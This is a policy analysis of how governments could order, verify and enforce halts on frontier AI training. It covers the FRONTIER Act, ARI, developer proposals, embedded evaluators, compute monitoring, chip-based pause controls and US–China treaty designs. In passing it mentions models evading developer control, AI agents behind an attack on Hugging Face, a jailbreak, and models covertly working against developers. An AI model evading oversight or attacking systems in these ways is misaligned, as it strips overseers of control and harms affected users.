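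The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of several things, such as helping someone make a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. "Imminent" means present or impending.

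The secretary could limit an order to certain users or purposes, or to use without specified safeguards. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. Without that default, a company could obey the order and still train a near-copy.

The procedure has two stages. The secretary first issues a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment, that lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the department itself runs. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it any number of times, with a new written finding each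 time.

A company that asked for a hearing on the first day would have an answer by about day 31, and the provisional order would lapse a week later unless the secretary had made it final. If the company waited until day 10 to ask, it might not have an answer until day 40. A full provisional order and a single final one would together last 135 days, longer than any halt governments have obtained so far except the one on Meta's use of Europeans' posts.

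Each order must state the criteria for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the danger has passed. The company can also apply for release and must receive a reply within 14 days. The June order against Anthropic had no such terms.

Under the bill, no court could review a provisional order until a final one had followed it, except on a claim that the law or the secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse, it seems no court could ever review it on other grounds. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but a single order could last 45 days, much longer than Anthropic's shutdown. A final order could be challenged in the federal district court in Washington, which would decide whether it was arbitrary or unlawful, not whether the judge would have made the same decision.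 The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

The fine for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day. A developer is "very large" under the bill only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years, or about $9 million a day, so the maximum fine would roughly double the cost of continuing for the smallest such developer. For one spending ten times as much, the fine is probably a weaker deterrent than the criminal penalty, which is up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order or directs someone else to.

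The secretary would learn of dangers mainly from the companies and from private inspectors. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, to assess their safety practices at least every six months. If the organisation finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, but it can't stop anything itself.

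The threshold for coverage is the weakest part of the FRONTIER Act. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The official in charge may raise that number but not lower it, so as algorithms improve, models as dangerous as today's could fall below it and outside the secretary's authority. The definition also refers to a model that "was trained" with this much computation, so it is unclear whether the secretary could stop a training run before it passed the threshold. ARI avoids the first problem by having the regulator adjust the threshold regularly, and the second by including any model whose developer intends to use that much computation.

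Section 8 would also become the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out another export-control order on that ground. But in June the department cited the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and an official could cite it again and argue that the restriction had a different ground. Section 9 would also bar states from imposing new disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Such duties make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although a court might have to decide whether "new" includes laws already passed.

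### Two Senate bills stopped by single objections

The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but one objection can block it. Two AI bills failed this way in September 2026.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wrote the first bill, the AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*, says it would require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency shut-off. On 16 September, the day Kennedy was due to introduce it, Rand Paul, another Republican, objected (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected no progress on Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed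 ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill.

A shut-off requirement would have been useful in September, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed. But someone also needs the authority to order a shutdown, which section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would provide.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted an AI Safety Board to have access to models 45 days before their release, a longer and firmer requirement than the voluntary 30 days in President Trump's executive order. Because the 45 days count back from release, the requirement would do little about a model that its developer was already using internally or never planned to sell. Access would also give reviewers time to find a danger, but would not in itself let them refuse the release. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill after a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after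 Republican objection*).

Neither defeat shows how a full vote would have gone. Talks on a broader, bipartisan safety bill had also stalled by 29 September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) found it unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the November election. Democrats then won both chambers. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors of all these measures will have to start again. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has promised comprehensive AI legislation, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that President Trump could veto it.

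### What developers and policy groups have proposed

On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. He wants developers to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models. Embedded evaluators would check a company's safety practices from inside the company, as outside assessors with access like an employee's. He also wants limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement and on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

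Amodei rejects a general pause, but his testing principle would let the government stop particular projects. Stanton quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block both commercial releases and internal training or use that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". He adds that these decisions should follow a well-defined administrative process so that they aren't arbitrary or secretive. "Unacceptable" is a broader test than the FRONTIER Act's "imminent" and leaves much more to the regulator's judgment. It could cover a training run whose dangers would appear only after months of further work.

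The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and contrasts this with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which makes the gap less hypocritical. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

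For the last principle, he suggested in September either limiting the computing power used for capabilities research or blocking models that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, because it rewards developers for making models safer. Parekh thinks this and the blocking power together amount to something close to a licence to train. Whether they do depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear, because a licence makes the project wait until the agency is satisfied, while a power to block alone lets it continue until the agency acts.

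Under OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June, CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release but could only recommend changes. OpenAI explicitly says that CAISI should not approve or block models. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint would therefore delay a release only for a short, fixed period, whatever the tests found. It also limits incident reports to deployed models, but the agents responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered seven weeks later, were still in testing.

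By November, OpenAI was asking for limits on capability itself. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that there is reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes notes that the essay refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress, though perplexity misses the gains from post-training. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as an agreement among AI laboratories. Parekh points out that the plan specifies no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. In June, OpenAI had proposed a public evaluator with no veto. In the later essay, Altman and Brockman are more willing to consider stopping, but they don't identify anyone who could make a company stop.

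ARI would give senior federal officials an emergency power over the development, internal use and release of AI models, including the power to recall models already in service. The power would apply only to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the losing side could appeal. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

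The ARI blueprint also contains a less conspicuous pause that might matter more in practice. Each developer's safety framework would have to state the conditions for stopping, and if someone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer should halt until the dispute was resolved. This puts the burden of proof on the developer even when there is no emergency. It could also stop much harmless work, so a statute would need to specify who can raise a dispute and how soon it must be settled.

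The alternative to these laws and bills is voluntary promises. On 29 September, the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei describes as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord has no enforcer, and a company that ignored it would break no law. Amodei argues for legislation on the grounds that one defecting company is enough to endanger the public.

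| Instrument | Status | Who could stop what | Trigger | Length | Review | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission: sale or supply in the EU | "Necessary and appropriate" | No limit | EU courts | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | In force | Nobody | – | – | – | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Nobody | – | – | – | $3 million for a repeat violation |
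| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Commerce secretary: training, internal use, release | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | Department hearing, then court | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison |
| ARI | Proposal | Senior officials: training, internal use, release | Present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours, longer if the government goes to court | Court, with appeal | – |
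| Amodei | Proposal | Government: training, internal use, release | Unacceptable risk | 60 to 90 days for the waiting period | A defined administrative process | – |
| OpenAI, June | Proposal | Nobody, but release waits for testing | A highly capable new model | Until testing ends or the deadline passes | – | – |

### Legal difficulties of a mandatory training halt

A statute that orders companies to stop training has to specify when they must stop. "Imminent catastrophic risk" gives no probability, and two careful people could disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster this year is "material". American courts would also decide for themselves what the phrase means, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) ended deference to agencies on unclear statutes.

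The June jailbreak shows how the secretary and Anthropic could each quote the FRONTIER Act in support of opposite conclusions. Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same exploit as Fable. Under one clause of the bill, a model is dangerous only if the help it gives with a weapon is "not publicly available", which would favour Anthropic. Another clause excludes information that the public can get elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model, so the comparison with other AI models would not count.

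Publishing the tests in advance would reduce the vagueness, but the bill gives the secretary a reason not to. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for making one, so a secretary who has published none could issue one without an assessment. Requiring the department to publish its methods before issuing final orders would be an easy fix.

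Due process is a manageable difficulty. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials close a dangerous mine immediately, before any hearing, partly because a prompt hearing and judicial review were available afterwards. The FRONTIER Act also puts the stop before the hearing, but its later protections are weaker because the department that issued the order also judges it and the courts must wait. ARI's 72-hour rule seems better. The government only has to file its request within 72 hours, so a dangerous project stays stopped while a judge considers the evidence. The main risk is that the order would lapse if the court took too long over a technical case.

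Developers could also object that a halt violates their freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. That ruling helps a company that wants to publish a model's weights. It might also help one that wants to sell access to a model's answers, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling helps much less with training, which is mostly private computation and communicates nothing to the public, so a training halt may be easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a release hold.

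A company could also object that a halt takes its property, because it leaves expensive chips idle and a half-finished model losing value. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and told courts to weigh the economic loss and the owners' expectations, among other things. A 135-day halt is far shorter, but a frontier model loses value much faster than land during a halt, and the secretary could keep renewing the order. If a company won, the usual remedy would be compensation from the government, and the halt could continue.

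## How would a regulator detect and stop a project that kept going?

If a government orders a developer to stop training its next model and the courts leave the order in force, the regulator has to define the forbidden work precisely enough to check for it, detect any that continues, stop it, and punish whoever carried on. No government appears to have taken a training halt through these steps, so the evidence comes from voluntary arrangements between developers and outside assessors, and from untried proposals.

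### Defining the forbidden work

An order against "improving frontier models" targets the right activity but gives an inspector almost nothing to check, because developers use the same chips, code and staff to serve customers, test safety and train new models. Inspectors can more easily check a rule about something that leaves a record, such as how many chips serve customers or which model a research team may use.

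The domestic plan from Lifland and colleagues offers four rules, each of which gives an auditor something different to check.

| Rule | What an auditor checks | Main strength | Flaw the group admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, with all computing power serving outside customers | How the company allocates its chips | Simple, with little setup | Only a stopgap |
| Minimum shares for customers and published safety research | Chip allocation, and whether the company has published the safety work | No need to separate safety from capabilities research | Only a proxy for risk |
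| No use of recent models to automate AI research | When a model finished training and who used it | Delays recursive self-improvement | Only a proxy for risk |
| Ceiling on the risk each company creates | Independent risk assessments | Rewards safer methods | Subjective, slow to prepare, and open to government abuse or incompetence |

The group believes that the US government could impose a pause today with essentially no further preparation, though preparing would make it cheaper and more effective. This is plausible for issuing the order but less plausible for checking compliance. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time running the model to produce attempts at a task, so a chip that is running a model may be part of a training run. A rule that bans training but allows companies to run models therefore works only if the models' answers go to outside customers. An auditor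 could check this by comparing the company's bills with the work its chips performed, and the order would have to specify that subsidiaries and partners don't count as customers.

Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government use an index of many benchmarks to measure capabilities when it adjusts the minimum shares. Ideally, the index would include some private tests, which companies can't train for. They also allow limited exceptions to the publication rule. Some exceptions are unavoidable because safety researchers study how models defeat monitoring, but each one gives a company a place to hide work from its competitors.

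Unlike the cruder rules, the risk ceiling would give companies a reason to agree to use algorithms that were ten times less efficient but safer, because using them would lower each company's assessed risk. A simple limit on computing power would penalise that choice. However, the group says auditors enforcing the ceiling would need to recognise when staff were using AI to automate AI research, and the limit on newer models depends on the same judgment.

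### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the people most likely to learn what a training run is for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument is even stronger for a training halt, since there may never be a finished model to test.

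Anthropic has so far given the fullest access. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which passages belong in them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

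Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November assessments, which were an early test of these terms. METR could still publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but can't check the reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the secrecy by saying that some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Neither reason would justify withholding it from a regulator. A law could require evaluators to give the government the full version in confidence while the public got the redacted one.

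OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, are narrower and differ from one assessor to the next.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and also publishes findings |
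| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed for that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December. OpenAI may ask to redact non-public information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. This restriction matters because a training pause or a limit on internal use would cover exactly these models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is more independent than the company's executives but is not a public authority.

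Publication can also be slow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but if a company were defying an order, the regulator would need the evidence within hours.

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI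 replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

These limits are awkward for a study of alignment, but they would be much worse for checking a halt. An employee who knew that forbidden training was continuing would have to be identified to the company before telling Apollo. Even then, under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would at least alert a regulator.

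Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks also has limits. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that bank supervisors work for the government, whereas METR has about 35 employees, accepts free model access from AI companies, has close social ties to their staff, and can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it there. The last objection is the most serious. The social ties are also a fair concern. Despite those ties, METR was evidently willing to disagree with its host about the early-warning threshold, but it could not have made its host stop.

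Some of the scepticism about evaluators applies less to halts than to safety assessments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Checking a halt is simpler because an evaluator needs to establish whether certain jobs ran. That requires access and some knowledge of computing, but no theory of what makes a model dangerous.

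A regulator would therefore want to change the evaluators' legal position more than their methods. It could set the number of evaluators, pay them through a levy on developers, and forbid companies from expelling them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Cloud and data-centre operators know who rents which chips, for how long, and how much electricity the chips draw. Suppose an operator reports that a customer used 50,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of a million billion operations a second. At full speed they would have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above a threshold of 10²⁶. Real training runs often achieve well under half of the chips' top speed, and at 40 per cent the total would be about 5 × 10²⁵. The report would justify an inspection, but the regulator could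 not tell from it whether the customer had broken the rule, or whether the chips were training a model or running one for users. A developer that owns its data centres also has no outside operator to report on it.

Electricity records have the same weakness. If a company obeys a halt by leaving its chips idle, power use falls sharply and anyone with access to the meter can see it. But power use may hardly change if the company obeys by using the chips to serve customers instead.

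An inspector could use the developer's own records of computer use to see what each job did and which model it changed. At OpenAI, the inspector could start with the jobs that Control Room tracks. Because the company writes the records, the inspector would compare them with an independent count of the chips. A hundred thousand chips running for 30 days provide 72 million chip-hours. If the records account for 98 per cent of those, the missing 1.44 million chip-hours could have performed about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of a 10²⁶ threshold. Records that complete would rule out a very large secret run within a month, but not a smaller one.

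Incident reports are little help in detecting a project that continues during a pause, because a well-contained project may never cause an incident. A regulator that relied on them would be most likely to catch careless developers.

Whistleblowers can reveal what other sources miss, such as an instruction to label capabilities research as safety work. Large projects involve many people, so a company could not easily assume that everyone on a secret training run would keep quiet. Lifland and colleagues note that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking for government help to pace the technology. But each employee sees only part of the work, and many would not know whether a pause covered a particular run. California's SB 53 protects some people who report catastrophic risks, but its main protections cover only employees whose job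 is to assess, manage or address critical safety risks. An engineer who notices unexplained computing jobs in a data centre might well fall outside that group. A law meant to enforce pauses should protect anyone who reports a breach, including contractors.

A regulator would need to compare several sources, because each is prone to different errors. A company might falsify its job records, but the false records would also have to match the operator's chip count, the electricity bill and what the company's staff remember.

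### Building the controls into the chips

Another approach is to make forbidden training difficult. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system for temporarily halting training above a compute threshold by restricting access to chips. They identify three places to intervene and expect the system to fail without any one of them.

The technical controls work through the hardware. A cap on FLOP would stop a system after a set amount of computation. Under offline licensing, a chip would need a new authorisation periodically to keep working. A fixed set would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of others, so nobody could combine thousands of them for a large run. Model locking would restrict which models a chip could run.

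Traceability means knowing where the chips are and who uses them. The paper proposes tracking key materials, keeping a global registry of computing equipment, recording each change of ownership, and requiring sellers to check their customers' identities, as banks do. The regulatory part consists of export controls, production limits and licensing schemes, which give officials the legal authority to demand the other measures.

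For each of these, the paper separates governance, enforcement and verification, and illustrates the difference with taxation. Parliament defines taxable income, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later look for people who underpaid. With chip licences, governance would mean setting the compute limit and deciding who gets a licence. Enforcement would include chips stopping when their licences expire and the later seizure of unlicensed chips. Verification would mean auditing chips and logs against the registry, and the results would help officials revise the rules.

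The comparison with withholding is a good one because a tax that employers deduct in advance needs far fewer lawsuits than one that people must volunteer to pay. A chip that won't run without a licence would likewise stop a project whose owners ignored the regulator. But the authors concede that not all the mechanisms are ready to deploy, particularly those that modify hardware. Even when they are, the huge number of chips that companies already own would probably lack the new features. A national regulator could set up a registry and customer checks much sooner, and these would help with inspections even if the hardware mechanisms were never deployed. Because the system relies on a compute threshold, it would also do little about a company that used an existing model to automate research.

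### Making the work stop

Once a regulator has evidence of a breach, it can begin with the company's own controls, such as OpenAI's Control Room. If the company refuses to use them, the regulator can turn to its cloud provider, which can suspend the company's account without its help. If the company owns the data centre, officials may need a court order and their own technicians, which will take longer.

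The regulator must also decide what happens to the half-trained model. Developers save copies at intervals so they can resume after a fault, and a company that keeps such a copy can restart training elsewhere. Destroying the copies would remove that risk, but it would destroy evidence and perhaps billions of dollars' worth of work before the review was complete. A better arrangement would be to encrypt the copies and give the key to a third party until the order ends.

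### Cases at the boundary

A rule about individual training runs may miss a programme of many smaller ones. Fifty experiments of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP use as much computation as one run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and together they can teach researchers a great deal about how to build a stronger model. The obvious remedy is to limit the total computation that a developer and its affiliates spend on research over, say, three months. The minimum shares proposed by Lifland and colleagues have this effect, since they limit the whole research budget however the company divides the work. Such a limit needs an exemption for small users, or it would burden universities and startups that pose no comparable danger.

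A developer allowed to repair safety flaws in an existing model could also use the further training to improve it, and updates during a waiting period raise the same problem. Lawmakers could count all later training towards a model's total computation, as the FRONTIER Act would, and allow only repairs that the regulator approves. The regulator should look more closely at any repair that uses a lot of computation, whatever its stated purpose.

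Internal use is hard to divide into permitted and forbidden parts. An engineer might use a model to fix customer-facing software in the morning and to design a training experiment in the afternoon, and some code serves both purposes. Having auditors classify every conversation would be expensive and intrusive. A cruder rule would require the company to remove the model from research teams' accounts and computers and to record any exceptions. This would stop some harmless uses, but an auditor could check compliance from a list of permissions.

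Work can also move abroad. An order that covers only a data centre at a given location would not stop the company from renting chips in another country, so the order should apply to the company, the subsidiaries it controls, and its transfers of model weights. The regulator could then punish the parent company at home, although it would need foreign help to inspect or seize the chips. Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

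### Would the penalties deter anyone?

A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would be roughly the size of the largest AI companies in 2026. A fine of 3 per cent of that revenue, the usual maximum for large developers under the EU AI Act, would cost it $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. In three months, the developer would normally take in $12.5 billion. If a three-month lead over its rivals raised sales by 24 per cent during that period, and half of the extra revenue were profit, the lead would cover the fine.

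That assumes that the regulator always catches the breach and always imposes the maximum. More generally, breaking the rule pays when the lead raises sales by more than

0.03 × p × T ÷ (m × L × R)

where p is the chance of being caught and fined, T is the turnover used to calculate the fine, m is the share of extra revenue that is profit, L is the length of the lead in years, and R is current annual revenue. If T and R are equal, they cancel out, so the result is the same for a large company as for a small one. They are not equal for a fast-growing company, because the EU calculates the fine from the previous financial year. If revenue has tripled since then, the fine is only 1 per cent of current revenue.

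| Lead and revenue | Increase in sales that pays for the fine if it is certain | If the chance of a fine is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, steady revenue | 24% | 12% |
| Six months, steady revenue | 12% | 6% |
| Three months, revenue tripled in a year | 8% | 4% |
| Six months, revenue tripled in a year | 4% | 2% |

A six-month lead could easily raise sales by more than 4 per cent in a market where customers switch to the best model. The calculation still overstates the fine's deterrent effect, because it ignores sales after the lead ends and any rise in the company's value. Gyges calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar business, and $1.5 billion is 0.15 per cent of that. However, a company that breached the pause might lose customers and staff, and a regulator that also banned the resulting model would remove much of the gain. A fine of 3 per cent will probably deter a developer with little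 to gain, but not one that expects to pull clearly ahead.

Losing access to computing power would hurt the developer more than the fine. If it could use none of its chips, it would lose as much revenue in 11 days as it would pay in the fine, and some customers would never return. Cutting off every customer would be hard to justify, so a regulator might take away only the chips used for training. This penalty has the advantage of taking back the time the developer gained by breaking the rule. If the developer expected an even chance of being caught, the regulator would have to take away more than two days of training for each day gained to make the gamble unattractive. Taking away training chips is also the best penalty for a startup that could never pay a large fine.

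The threat of prison should deter executives more than a company fine, which shareholders can bear for them, when the company has a great deal to gain and investigators can show who gave the instruction. Requiring a named executive to certify compliance every month would make personal responsibility easier to prove. But managers who fear prison may write less down and discourage staff from reporting mistakes, so the criminal offence should cover only deliberate breaches and false certificates, and prompt reports of accidental breaches should earn leniency.

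Even prison might not deter an executive who believed that the first company to build superintelligence would soon be too powerful to prosecute. A regulator would have to stop such a person by finding the project early and taking away its computing power.

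## How could a pause between countries be verified?

A government can inspect its own companies' data centres and take away their chips. It can do this in another country only with that country's consent, so a pause covering both the United States and China depends on what each will let the other check. If both stop improving frontier models, both avoid the dangers of a race and neither falls behind. But either might gain more by secretly continuing while the other keeps its word, and each knows the other is tempted too. A government that expects its rival to cheat will probably not stop, even if it would rather everyone stopped. Verification can solve this only if it uncovers a secret project early enough for the other side to respond.

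### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty. They believe developers are not on track to align superintelligence before building it, and they want a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would form an executive council that decides by consensus and could later admit other countries. A technical body would run the monitoring.

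| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |

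The ban's compute threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the ban's limit. Companies could keep selling the models they already had. The treaty also has a capability trigger that lets the technical body stop an approved run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, and keep it stopped until the body judges it safe.

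To make the limits enforceable, countries would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into a monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Countries would update a register of their clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Monitoring would begin at the chip factories, and the council could limit how many chips they made each year.

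Small clusters would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could find data centres with 10,000 H100s fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. At the same speed, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and 100 would reach it in about four months. The treaty therefore needs an accurate count of chips as well as searches for suspicious buildings.

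The treaty also bans research that would make general-purpose training much more effective, help developers split a training run across hidden sites, or improve AI chips. According to the paper, restricting research is regrettable, but better algorithms would otherwise defeat a limit on computation. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, about two chips could do the work of the original 16 after two years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

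A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But because the council would decide by consensus, China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the convention gives the inspected country no right to refuse. No country has yet used its right under the convention to demand such an inspection.

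An accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions, but again only by consensus. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would not need the council's permission, though the council would review the attack afterwards. A country might therefore find it legally easier to attack a suspicious site than to inspect it. Removing the accused country's vote on inspections would fix the worst of this problem, but both governments may have insisted on that vote as a condition of joining.

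### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different design, called Plan A, in the form of a scenario. The group recommends the plan and does not present it as a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted, and they delay it until 2040. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the main dates:

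- **2029:** the two countries agree to avoid a race to superintelligence.
- **2035:** they pause frontier development when AI reaches the level of top human experts.
- **2040:** they restart it.

During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters. Researchers would also have to work in the open. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would need strong protection against cyberattack.

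Under Plan A, the pause would start much later than under the draft treaty, and at a far higher level of capability. Both countries would first have years to study powerful models and build up the inspection system. But by 2035 a country that cheated could do its secret research with models as good as the best human scientists, so inspections would have to be much better than under the treaty.

Inspections also can't stop a country that breaks the deal openly. For this case, Plan A proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep running. China could withhold the messages if it detected a breach. This would also reduce the risk that a country leaving the pause would use its stockpiled chips to make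 a very fast jump in capability.

A threat to switch off chips is more believable than a threat to bomb them, because carrying it out is less likely to start a war. But the arrangement would give a rival power over services that millions of people depend on, and a false alarm could be very expensive. Scher and colleagues considered a similar arrangement, with American and Chinese officials installing kill switches in each other's clusters, but left it out of their draft. Both versions need chips that a hostile government can't secretly modify.

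In the Plan A scenario, the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation, but Lifland and colleagues have since suggested that the United States might start with domestic rules and try to extend them abroad. An inspection system that already worked on American companies would at least give negotiators something tested to offer.

### What inspectors could check, and how soon

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long different verification methods would take to prepare, assuming a government that is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating and can tamper with its own chips.

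| Method | Technology needed | Access needed | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Nothing new | Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Under a year |
| Satellite images | Existing satellites | None | Under a year |
| Locating chips by timing their replies | Chips with a well-protected secret key | An internet connection | 2 to 4 years |
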